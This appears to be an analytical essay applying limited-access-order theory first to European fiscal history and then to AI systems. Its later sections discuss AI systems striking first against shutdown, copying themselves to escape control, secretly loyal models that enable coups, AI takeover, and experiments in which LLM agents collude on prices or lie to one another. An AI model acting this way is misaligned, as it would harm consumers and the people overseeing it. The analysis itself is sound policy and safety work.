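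The Taiping example is ambiguous. To defeat the rebels, the court also had to let provincial officials raise their own armies, which weakened its control of armed force in the decades before the dynasty fell in 1912. Its revenue was already low in the 1780s, at less than half a gram of gold per head, compared with about 11 grams in England and 15 in the Dutch Republic. Dincecco and Wang report the suggestion that emperors kept taxes low because they could not supervise distant tax collectors, whose greed might provoke revolts. A defender of the concentration reading could therefore argue that imperial China had an army without rivals but too little administration to enforce general rules.

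Imperial China did have one impersonal rule. Most men could sit the civil service examinations, and for centuries clerks copied out the papers so that examiners would not recognize the handwriting. But the examinations chose who would join the privileged group. They gave nobody the right to form a company or a party, and they tied ambitious families to the throne. A ruler without rivals can evidently treat applicants alike while keeping every independent organization weak.

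### Taxes and parliaments in eleven countries

*Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913* (Dincecco 2009) comes closest to a statistical test of the two conditions. Dincecco collected annual tax revenues for 11 countries and classified each country in each year as fiscally centralized or fragmented, and as limited or absolutist. A country was fiscally centralized once its national government taxed at uniform rates throughout the territory. It had limited government once parliament gained a stable right, lasting at least 20 years, to control the national budget every year.

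He expected fragmented states to raise little revenue because each province tried to leave the burden to the others, and absolutist states to do the same because taxpayers feared that the king would waste the money on wars. His regressions control for wars, domestic conflict, urbanization, changes in the world's gold stock and fixed differences between countries.

| Regime | Average revenue per head (grams of gold) | Estimated coefficient | Implied gain over fragmented and absolutist |
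|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented and absolutist | 2.40 | – | – |
| Centralized and absolutist | 7.68 | 0.22 | 25% |
| Fragmented and limited | 12.15 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Centralized and limited | 12.56 | 0.62 | 86% |

Dincecco reads the coefficients directly as percentages. Because he measured revenue in logarithms, the true gains are the larger ones in the last column.

The Dutch Republic, with 76 years of data, is the only country in the fragmented and limited category, so the comparison in which limits on the ruler appear to account for nearly all of the gain, and centralization for almost none, depends on it. Among the six larger countries before 1850, the implied gain is 43 percent for the Dutch Republic and 85 percent for states that were both centralized and limited, which makes centralization look much more important.

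Poland–Lithuania belongs in the same category as the Dutch Republic but is not in the sample. It taxed its people far more lightly than the Dutch did, so including it would have lowered the category's average. It disappeared partly for lack of revenue, and a sample of countries that survived long enough to leave good records will tend to overstate the success of arrangements that often led to a state's collapse.

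The Netherlands is a better comparison because it had three of the four combinations at different times. Each of the republic's seven provinces had its own taxes, but taxes were uniform within Holland, the richest province. In the eighteenth century Holland raised 5 to 8 grams more per head than the republic as a whole. The country centralized its taxes in 1806 under French control, and the constitution of 1815 let King Willem I spend the money almost freely. Under him, revenue per head was 2 to 6 grams lower than under the republic, and public debt rose above 200 percent of national output. When the state of his finances became public in 1839, parliament rejected his budget, and he gave up the throne. Revenue grew steadily after 1848, when parliament gained control of annual budgets. Dutch experience suggests that meeting both conditions is better than meeting one, and that centralizing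 first under an unchecked ruler can leave a state worse off for a generation.

By Dincecco's dates, centralization nevertheless came before limited government in eight of the 11 countries, with a median gap of 34 years. Italy got both in 1861, Denmark had no stable limits by 1913, and only the Netherlands had limited government first. This order fits the concentration reading, but the definitions exaggerate how strongly. Long before parliaments controlled annual budgets, local assemblies and nobles in many of these countries could refuse new taxes. Dincecco describes a vicious circle in which kings seized money because parliaments would not grant it, and parliaments would not grant it because kings seized it. So elites could often withhold revenue before centralization, even though the data record that ability as absent.

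Dincecco also used a statistical procedure to find the turning points in each country's revenue without specifying when the regimes changed. Several of the turning points matched his dates for regime changes. Prussia's average revenue rose by 145 percent in the decade after 1806, when the state centralized, and France's rose by 40 percent after 1869, just before limited government began there. But there were wars around most of these dates, and Prussia's revenue also rose by 93 percent around 1713 without any change of regime.

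*State Capacity and Long-Run Economic Performance*, a later study by Dincecco and Katz of the same number of countries, found a significant direct link between fiscal centralization and economic growth. Neither study measured who controlled the soldiers. Prussia had a unified army long before it had uniform taxes, so the date when a state centralized taxation is a poor guide to when it centralized control of force.

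### An index of the doorstep conditions

Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn (2012), in *Institutional Transformations, Polity and Economic Outcomes*, measured military control directly. They scored 108 countries on each of the three doorstep conditions and set the sample average at 1. The military score averages three components:

- *Control of the official armed forces*: whether political leaders control them, whether parliament oversees them, and whether the head of government is a military officer.
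- *Military interference in politics*: whether the armed forces take part in political life or interfere with the law, and whether the defense minister is an officer.
- *Armed violence*: how safe people and property are, and how much ethnic, religious, regional or underground political violence there is.

Colombia scored 1.06 for rule of law among elites and 1.01 for lasting organizations but only 0.64 for military control, which fits its history. Other military scores are harder to accept. Kazakhstan and the United States both scored 1.18, and Israel scored 0.79, just below China's 0.80. Quiet countries whose generals stay out of public view score well on the index. It doesn't measure whether the army answers to a government that others can remove, so a secure dictatorship can also score well.

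All three scores rise together with income and democracy. To test which causes which, Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn used a method called identification through heteroskedasticity on 93 countries with data for 2009. The method needs two groups of countries in which chance events differ in size, and they used 57 former European colonies and 36 other countries. If income varies much more in one group for reasons unrelated to the courts, and the quality of the courts varies with it there, income probably affects the courts. Their main estimates for military control are below, with asterisks marking those they treat as statistically significant.

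| Other variable | Effect of military control on it | Its effect on military control |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law for elites | 0.18 | 0.09* |
| Lasting organizations | −0.09 | 0.26* |
| Democracy | 0.00 | 0.32* |
| Income per head | −0.09 | 0.05 |

Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn conclude that control of the military tends to follow other improvements rather than lead them. South Korea, which is not in their sample, followed that order when it brought its generals under control after 1987. The one significant effect of military control appeared when they added income inequality to the model. Better control reduced inequality, with a coefficient of −0.15, and higher inequality led to better control, with a coefficient of 0.85. Both results held when they divided the countries by geography instead.

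These estimates count against the simplest concentration reading, but less than they appear to in the table. The estimated effect of military control on the rule of law is the largest in its column, but its margin of error runs from about −0.14 to 0.49, so a substantial effect remains possible. The method also requires the size of chance variation to differ between the two groups. In the model with inequality, that difference was not significant for military control, democracy or income, which makes the links among those three especially hard to estimate.

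A deeper problem is that this method assumes each condition has the same effect in both groups of countries. North, Wallis and Weingast argue that the same institution works differently in limited and open access orders, and rich open societies are more common among the countries that were never colonies. If they are right, a single coefficient for all countries averages two different relationships.

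### Strong government as a second path

A country might also grow quickly before it meets any of the doorstep conditions. Meisel and Ould Aoudia (2008), in *La « bonne gouvernance » est-elle une bonne stratégie de développement ?*, looked for the institutions that accompany lasting accelerations in growth and found two routes. One resembles the doorstep path. On the other, which several Asian countries took, a strong government coordinates investment and makes the future more predictable, even though courts are weak and much business depends on personal ties. Better courts and independent organizations come much later. Meisel and Ould Aoudia say that North, Wallis and Weingast overlooked this route.

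Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn's estimates are compatible with it, since higher income improved both the rule of law (0.47) and lasting organizations (0.25). But they reply that a government can only coordinate in this way if its elites already agree to put development first and keep to that agreement. That requires some rule of law among them. South Korea under Park Chung-hee is a test of this reply. His government coordinated very effectively while it froze private lenders' loans, so whatever agreement existed covered little beyond the chaebols. The second path supports the concentration reading as an account of growth, but it is incomplete as an account of open access, because a government that has delivered growth by choosing winners may continue to do so.

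The most recent evidence on combining strong government with good institutions comes from the International Monetary Fund. In *Forging Strength*, Imam and Jalles (2025) studied up to 130 countries from 1970, with data on state capacity ending in 2015. Their index of state capacity combines 21 indicators of a government's ability to tax, coerce and administer. They measured institutions with the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness and a separate index of political and civil liberties. They identified years in which a country improved unusually fast compared with its own past, then tracked income per head for eight years.

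Sudden gains in state capacity had no significant effect on growth at any point in the following eight years, although the paper's abstract describes their effects as positive and persistent. Gains in government effectiveness raised income by about 2 percent after eight years, and gains in liberties raised it by about 4 percent. The effect of liberties came from emerging and developing countries and was not significant in advanced ones.

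The combination mattered more than either part alone, which matches the reconciled account. In advanced economies, a gain in state capacity reduced income where government effectiveness was low and raised it where effectiveness was high. Imam and Jalles argue that a bigger administration without accountability can simply mean more red tape and opportunities for officials to enrich themselves.

However, the result depends heavily on how the measures are labelled. The World Bank's rating covers the quality of public services and the competence of civil servants, which many people would call state capacity. Under that label, the same estimates would show that capacity helps growth on its own. The index of liberties is a cleaner measure of limits on government, but it does not measure whether those limits came from a balance among elites.

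### Counting transitions and measuring parity

None of these data sets measures elite parity. A researcher would have to estimate each faction's chance of winning a fight that usually never happened. Inferring parity from peace between factions, or its absence from one faction's quick victory, is circular because parity is supposed to explain those outcomes. The nearest substitutes are measures of constraints on the ruler, such as Dincecco's limited government or the executive constraints in the doorstep index. But these constraints are a supposed result of parity, and a ruler may also accept them because of foreign pressure, as in Taiwan, or because he needs loans.

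There are also far fewer independent cases than observations. Dincecco's data cover 1,515 country-years, but France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia all centralized their taxes because of the French Revolution and the wars that followed it. Where a foreign army imposed the reform, its effect on revenue is easier to estimate, because the country's own prosperity is less likely to have caused it. But four reforms with one origin can't show what a country would do if left alone. The same problem applies to the roughly 25 open access orders that North, Wallis and Weingast count, many of which copied their institutions from others or received them from an occupying power.

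Two-way causation is the hardest problem for any claim about which condition comes first. Democracy improves control of the military in Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn's estimates, and in Colombia elections helped preserve private armies. Data from 2009 alone can't show which change began such a process. Better evidence would record, decade by decade, how many soldiers each major faction commanded and how much of the state's revenue it could cut off, both in countries that opened and in those that never did.

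## Many AI systems of similar strength: what the parity reading implies

Several companies now build AI systems of nearly equal ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. If such systems come to control large resources, they might resemble the factions of a limited access order, with none strong enough to overpower the rest. North, Wallis and Weingast wrote about human societies, so this comparison extends their theory, and the result depends on who the factions are.

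### Who the factions would be

States have their own interests and resources, as do the companies that build and run AI systems. An AI system has them only if it pursues goals its owner did not choose and can act without the owner's permission. Under present law, the system is the owner's property, and the owner can shut it down.

| Faction | What makes it strong | An impersonal rule | Possible enforcer |
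|---|---|---|---|
| States | Weapons, chips, energy | The same limits on AI for every country | None above the states |
| Companies | Money, chips, customers, capable models | The same access to chips and markets for any company | National courts |
| AI systems with their own goals | Ability to damage rivals, control of chips and energy, services that others need | The same rights to own, trade and sue, whoever built the system | Human courts, or the systems jointly |

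Companies are already subject to states with a monopoly of force, so parity between companies can only mean a similar ability to withhold money, chips or services. States have no common enforcer, and the models of bargaining and war apply to them with little change. AI systems with their own goals are the new case, and most arguments about law among AI systems concern them.

A rule is impersonal only if it applies to AI agents regardless of who built or runs them. If a marketplace lets any agent trade but accepts complaints only from certain companies' agents, its rule is anonymous but not impersonal, like that of the medieval merchant guilds. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents without shared rules or a way to settle disputes do not form a society, however often they interact.

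### Why matched systems might want common law

In the earlier bargaining example, matched factions preferred general rules to privileges only if the rules raised their total income. The same condition should apply to AI systems that cannot overpower one another. Property rights would let each system invest without guarding everything it owns. Contracts would let one side deliver before the other pays, and a neutral way to settle disputes would keep a broken deal from turning into a fight.

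The most developed argument of this kind concerns people and AI systems, not rival AI systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that a company will usually shut down or retrain a system whose goals only partly match the company's. A capable system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike before it. A treaty against attacking would not help, because the side that was attacked would no longer be able to sue. The paper therefore proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. Courts can enforce small trades, and a long series of them can be worth more than winning a conflict.

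In Salib and Goldstein's simplest model, destroying an unprepared opponent is worth 10, and each round of honored contracts adds 4 to both sides. Trading therefore beats attacking if it lasts three rounds, which bring each side 12, but not if it lasts only two, which bring 8. If both sides attack, each gets 2, and a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Each side should therore trade if it expects the other to trade and attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights early, while people could still dominate the systems, would be a believable sign that people intend to trade because it would require a sacrifice.

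The argument should carry over to rival AI systems, but only if they differ from one another. Salib and Goldstein illustrate gains from trade with a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because that half hour of her time is worth more. Two AI systems with the same skills and chips have fewer trades like this to make. Common rules would therefore attract systems that are similar in strength but good at different things, while near-identical systems might gain more from fixing prices together.

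The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier case for law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He wrote that someone choosing a country to live in cares more about whether its people obey the law than about how they answer surveys on values. Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people, so that people could live off their property after their skills lost value. A later post on his blog, *Chalmers Reply #2*, suggested that each generation could pay the next to keep specific loyalties, an approach that seemed easier than proving that AI systems would always have benign values. In reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* pointed out that an AI that wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them.

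Another reply, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, raised the obvious worry that a powerful system would seem to gain from taking a person's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything the person might produce. The writer had come to find Hanson's view somewhat more plausible, but the worry remains serious.

The blogger Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that fear of setting a precedent can protect the weak from theft. The other forty-nine American states could take about $1 trillion in wealth from Alaskans, and Alaska could not stop them. They don't, mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. AI systems that robbed people would likewise have to worry about which of them would be robbed next. This is close to Weingast's argument that group B should treat a theft from group A as a threat to itself. If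 Guive is right, the weak can keep their property without soldiers or useful skills, provided they live under the same law as the strong.

Polish nobles and Irish Protestants kept their own property safe while denying that safety to peasants and Catholics. In both places, the line between insiders and outsiders was clear enough that robbing outsiders did not frighten insiders. Guive recognizes that property rights reserved for AI systems could replace general ones, but thinks mixed coalitions of people and AI systems are at least as likely. The history of limited access orders is less reassuring, because they usually protect only insiders, and parity among the insiders does nothing to prevent this.

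### One economy or separate domains

Olson's point that intermingled rivals cannot simply divide the country also applies to AI systems that serve the same customers, run in the same data centers and work inside the same organizations.

Guive reaches a similar conclusion from colonial history. The clearest case of total expropriation in Guive's account is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where Europeans suddenly met a small population that had been isolated for about 12,000 years. By analogy, people are in most danger if a separate, powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly. People are safer if many kinds of AI system gradually join organizations alongside humans, because the systems then could not easily seize human property without disrupting their own dealings.

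But AI systems of similar strength could easily be kept separate. A company can run its models only on its own chips, and a government can ban foreign systems. Each would then set the rules in its own domain, and they could keep the peace with one another through treaties while keeping their domains closed. Technical standards that let agents from different companies deal with one another might therefore matter as much to the parity reading as equal capability does.

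### Copies and collusion

A thousand running copies of one model could count as a thousand actors or as one. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan asked whether "one AI" means a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behavior), the weights plus the software around them, or each separate conversation. Salib doubted that there is a natural unit. He would choose whichever unit made the law easiest to administer, and would group together systems that have similar goals and can communicate with each other.

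The theory suggests that copies acting together on shared interests are one faction, however many there are, while copies that work for different owners and control separate budgets may be several. The number of copies matters most for voting. If each agent has a vote, 60 copies of one system can outvote 40 rivals, and the owner can add more copies overnight. Property is harder to multiply, because copying an agent does not copy its chips or money. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to copy themselves without oversight, partly because many coordinated copies could upset the incentives for peace.

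*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Parity is supposed to reduce conflict, but the restraint that keeps rivals from fighting may also help them collude. Eric Drexler argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that collusion becomes harder as systems become more numerous and varied.

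In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested how variety affects prices. Four language models each ran a competing firm for 200 periods. They saw past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. At the competitive price of 1.33, each firm earned 0.08 a period. At 2.05, the most profitable price for the group, each earned 0.20. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34, so keeping prices high required each firm to forgo that gain.

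When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. Firms using Gemini captured 72 percent, and firms using DeepSeek captured 24 percent. Firms using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Markets with mixed models were, on the whole, no less collusive than single-model markets, and only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, and Claude and DeepSeek earned more than Gemini by charging slightly less. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a similar leader-follower pattern between models of different sizes.

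These firms shared a rent at their customers' expense without any agreement or legal privilege, so having different AI systems of similar strength is weak protection. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, and stronger models may behave differently. The experiment also fixed the number of sellers, whereas under open access newcomers would be free to undercut the four firms.

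### When capabilities change quickly

Salib acknowledged in the interview that peace through trade depends on both sides expecting to trade indefinitely. If both can foresee a date after which one side will gain more from fighting, the other has a reason to attack before then. The weaker faction in the earlier example faced the same choice over several years, but for AI systems the balance could shift within months.

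Rapid change need not undo a bargain, however. The theory implies that a lead that keeps changing hands may support impersonal rules, provided no leader has time to make its control permanent. If the strongest system stays ahead for only three months and permanent control takes a year to secure, today's leader will probably soon be behind, so it benefits from rules that protect whoever is behind. American parties that expected to lose some elections had the same reason to open company charters to everyone. If permanent control took only a month to secure, even a three-month lead would be dangerous, because its holder could take control before falling behind and the rules would protect nobody.

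Salib and Goldstein would slow such shifts by forbidding AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and requiring them to report how they use computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how much it helped the system escape control. Rival systems might want similar limits on one another, but they would need to verify compliance. Guive doubts that sharing source code would be enough, because neural networks are opaque even when inspected. A jointly built "treaty bot" could enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

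A little experimental evidence suggests that unequal stakes weaken cooperation. In the repeated games of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents showed restraint when they valued the outcome to a similar degree, but switched suddenly to selfish play when the difference became large. Trust between agents also collapsed as the game neared its end, as Salib's point about known end dates would predict.

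### Societies of agents

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah 2026) is the closest test of equality against dominance. Four copies of one model drew money from a shared pool that started at $120. Whatever they left doubled each round, up to a maximum of $120, so they could take half without shrinking the pool. If they left less than $12, it collapsed. In the first version, the four had equal rights. In the second, a "boss" chose after seeing what the others had taken. In the third, a "king" did the same but could take everything left. In the fourth, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, based on five runs per entry.

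| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal agents clearly did better, but they were also copies of one model, so their success may be due as much to similarity as to equality. The experimenter gave the king his power, and the others had no way to resist. The game also had no outsiders, so it shows restraint within a group but does not test whether the group would let others in.

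Equality did not guarantee order in Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*. They put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days with equal resources and a constitution that nothing enforced. They ran five such worlds, changing only the models:

- Claude agents all survived, committed no crimes and added 32 articles to the constitution. Logs also showed 18 cases in which an agent falsely told others that it had run out of credits.
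- Grok agents fought and burned buildings, and all of them were dead within four days.
- Gemini agents all survived, but theft, arson and assault continued throughout.
- GPT-5-mini agents never voted on anything, and none survived.
- In a town with all four models, three agents survived. It had the most unequal distribution of credits of the three towns with survivors, and two Gemini agents committed 91 percent of the violations.

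All five worlds began with exact parity, so parity cannot explain why they ended so differently. The published figures come from one representative run per world, using cheaper models, and do not reliably rank the companies. They do show that the agents' dispositions can outweigh the distribution of strength, which the two-specialist model leaves out.

Agents can also write useful rules when there is enough to share. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a fishery under rules they proposed, voted on and had the software carry out. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed everyone, which fits the bargaining example.

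The agents in that fishery could rely on neutral software to apply their rules, but rival companies have no such neutral enforcer. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, divided ten agents among three organizations, one of which ran the platform. When the researchers programmed that organization to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld 55 false accusations against the others. When every organization checked each action for itself, no crimes or false convictions occurred. That result followed largely from the design, and two of the three researchers had designed the protocol. The more informative result is that the victims did not manage the joint resistance on which Weingast's model relies. They kept complaining to the dishonest organization and never proposed expelling its agents, although they could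 have.

Some agents have delegated enforcement instead. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents began in Hobbesian anarchy, handed over the power to enforce their agreements and became prosperous. Such results depend heavily on the setting. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents' values, costs and instructions the same in a simulated market and found that changing the rules of exchange changed the outcome. When an experimenter supplies a town hall, a vote and a police station, the agents start with much of a state already in place.

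### People outside the bargain

If AI systems of similar strength behaved like most elites in history, they would share privileges among themselves. They could reserve chips, energy and enforceable contracts for one another, and people, like peasants, would be unable to punish them for breaking an agreement. A bargain among AI systems could therefore be peaceful and stable without creating an open access order.

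People could lose influence even without such a bargain. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary incentives could lead institutions to rely on AI instead of people, without a hostile system or a sudden breakthrough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. But if progress continues, impersonal rules would not stop this shift, because people could lose every fair competition for work and influence.

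On the reconciled account, people keep a share only while they can withhold something the systems need. Salib and Goldstein think human labor could keep its value even if AI systems became better at every task. A system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not run on chips. A system short of energy might do better to seize the power supply, because people use energy too. Filan added that wages could fall below what people need to live on, and Salib agreed. For further leverage, Salib and Goldstein suggest a mechanism that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. It would hurt AI systems more than people, and it would not need to work every time to make an attack risky.

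Salib and Goldstein's proposal is also anonymous rather than fully impersonal, in Wallis and North's terms, because it treats a party according to the kind of entity it is. AI systems could own property and make contracts, but they would have no right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. Giving AI systems the same rights as people would be riskier for people. If a system could copy itself freely and each copy could vote or form a party, open access would favor whoever could copy fastest, and people would soon be a small minority.

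## Who commands AI-operated force: what the concentration reading implies

Rival AI systems that trade under common rules still need somebody to make the losing side of a lawsuit pay. The concentration reading implies that they can't do this themselves, and that a single authority would have to be able to shut down, seize or outfight any of them. That authority would probably need capable AI of its own. Who gives it orders would then matter much more than how evenly matched the other systems are.

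The authority could be an ordinary government that uses AI to pick drone targets, monitor a city's cameras and assess taxes. This is dangerous even if every system obeys perfectly. Civilians have kept control of unified armies partly because soldiers might disobey, and partly because the state needed other people's taxes and labor.

### What an army needs from people

In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, head of the government. The army's commanders would not fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected ministers fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days, although nobody had driven his troops out of the city.

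Refusing an order often does not stop others from carrying it out. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed at least several hundred people in early June.

Automation could remove even this unreliable protection, beginning with the soldiers. Suppose a coup needs ten units to obey and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, all ten obey only 11 percent of the time. If machines that always obey replace five of the units, the chance rises to 33 percent. If machines replace all ten, nobody is left to refuse. Partial automation may have a larger effect than this because real officers watch one another, as Myerson's captains do, and an officer who knows that half the force is certain to obey has less reason to refuse.

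Automated policing would hinder civilians who might resist. In Weingast's game, a robbed group needs a second group to notice the theft and join the resistance. Software that reads messages and recognizes faces could identify the organizers before they reach the second group.

Officials can restrain a coup by refusing to work for its leaders, because a country is worth little to a ruler who can't administer it. In the earlier coup example, civilian resistance cut the state's value from 100 to 30, so a 70 percent chance of seizing it was worth only 21. If software ran the tax office and the payment system, resistance might cut the state's value only to 80, and the same chance would be worth 56.

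Cheaper armies also weaken taxpayers. In the earlier funding example, groups that paid 55 and 45 could each stop an army that cost 60 by withholding their money. If machines cut the cost to 40, either group's money covers the army, so neither can stop it alone. A government that owned profitable data centers and robot factories might not need either group, much as a ruler with an oil field can ignore most of his subjects.

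These changes could happen separately. Robots need repairs, chips and electricity, and people will supply much of that for some time. A country that automated its infantry but kept human tax collectors and power-plant workers would still have part of the protection that Germany had in 1920.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined how political leaders, officers or company executives might exploit such changes. They describe three dangers:

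- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could order robots and administrative software that follow his instructions instead of the law. He might do this legally, and gradually, as ordinary modernization.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company could train a model to serve that person while appearing to serve its buyer. Once AI systems do most AI research, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors.
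- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control AI far ahead of everyone else's and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. They would have the equivalent of a large expert staff, none of whom could leak the plot or resign.

Each danger removes a different restraint on a coup. AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader do not refuse that leader's orders. If their loyalty is secret, other groups cannot see the breach they would have to react to. If one group has exclusive access to the systems, elites no longer have parity. No one has attempted a coup of this kind, so the analysis rests on reasoning about past coups and likely technology.

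Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to set rules against AI systems helping with coups, and to write those rules into training and contracts. Auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and strong security would keep insiders from tampering with them. Armed forces would buy from several suppliers, and several institutions would have access to the most capable systems, so that critics of a government could use AI as good as its own.

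Sharing powerful systems more widely also gives more people a chance to misuse them, and a machine able to refuse a coup order may also refuse a lawful one. Researchers who want AI to stay under human control usually train it to accept correction, and a general right to disobey would work against that. But a soldier who puts down his rifle is much less dangerous than one who turns it on his officers, and developers could similarly let machines decline to act without letting them resist shutdown.

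The law's requirements can also be unclear during a crisis. South Korea's president had a legal power to declare martial law in 2024, so a robot that checked only for a valid decree would have deployed. One with a fixed rule against obstructing the legislature would have let the lawmakers through.

In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that a human coup attempt would make it easier for AI systems with their own goals to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily have other people check it. If so, safeguards against human plotters would also protect against an AI takeover, and a sensible plotter would have a selfish reason to hesitate.

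### Substitutes for refusal

The two historical safeguards against the misuse of a unified army were agreement on what counts as misuse and the ability of unarmed groups to punish it. Anything that replaces soldiers' refusal to follow orders has to support at least one of these safeguards.

Divided command can make it harder for one person to gain enough force. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a plotter has subverted any given supplier of military robots, and that the risks are independent.

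| Arrangement | Chance that the plotter has enough force |
|---|---|
| One supplier builds all the robots | 10% |
| Three suppliers, and controlling one is enough for a coup | 27% |
| Three suppliers, and a coup needs two | 2.8% |
| Three suppliers, and a coup needs all three | 0.1% |

Splitting the force among suppliers therefore backfires if each part is strong enough to win alone. The lower figures also assume that the three suppliers are independent, which they would not be if they all adapted the same underlying model. The parts would still have to answer to the same political authority, as an army and a navy do.

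Control of chips and electricity is the closest equivalent to Parliament's control of money. A legislature, or several companies, could stop supplying the data centers that an automated army relies on. This gives unarmed groups something to withhold, but a cutoff works slowly because drones carry their own chips and batteries, and a coup can succeed in a night. Soldiers can also capture a data center, whereas Kapp's soldiers could not force millions of strikers to work.

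Legal limits built into the systems would support agreement. A published list of forbidden acts, such as firing on a legislature, would apply to every machine, and nobody could bribe or frighten a machine into ignoring it. However, one software update could change every robot in an army, whereas each of 600,000 soldiers has a separate conscience. The limits are therefore only as good as the control over updates. A country could require approval from the defense ministry, the legislature and a court, but each extra approval would delay urgent repairs and could block good updates, much as the veto held by Poland's nobles blocked legislation. If five bodies must approve and each independently accepts a good update 90 percent of the time, only 59 percent of good updates get through.

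Outside inspection helps people learn about a breach in time to react, but inspectors can't punish anyone. Most current proposals call for inspecting companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, would have an independent evaluator publish a review of each leading developer's risk reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* calls for examining the government itself. Congress would ban specified types of AI from certain protected government uses. To get an exception, the president would have to describe the system, its safeguards, its authorized users and any permitted modifications, and get Congress to pass a law approving it.

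This resembles England's Mutiny Acts, except that those acts expired. Withdrawing an open-ended approval would take another law, which the president could veto, so an American version would be much stronger if each approval lapsed after a year.

### The fight over blocking power

In late 2026 the main American dispute was over the government's power to stop companies. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

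In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He considers stopping development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he also suggested that government should be able to block training or releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

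Amodei's reasoning is close to the concentration reading. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. With such parity among developers, a company that waits alone loses ground to those that don't, so some of them now want an enforcer. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on the same day.

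David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers its regulator to serve itself. He had attacked a related bill in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

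A uniform rule can protect the biggest companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. In North, Wallis and Weingast's terms, the companies that could afford to comply would collect a rent.

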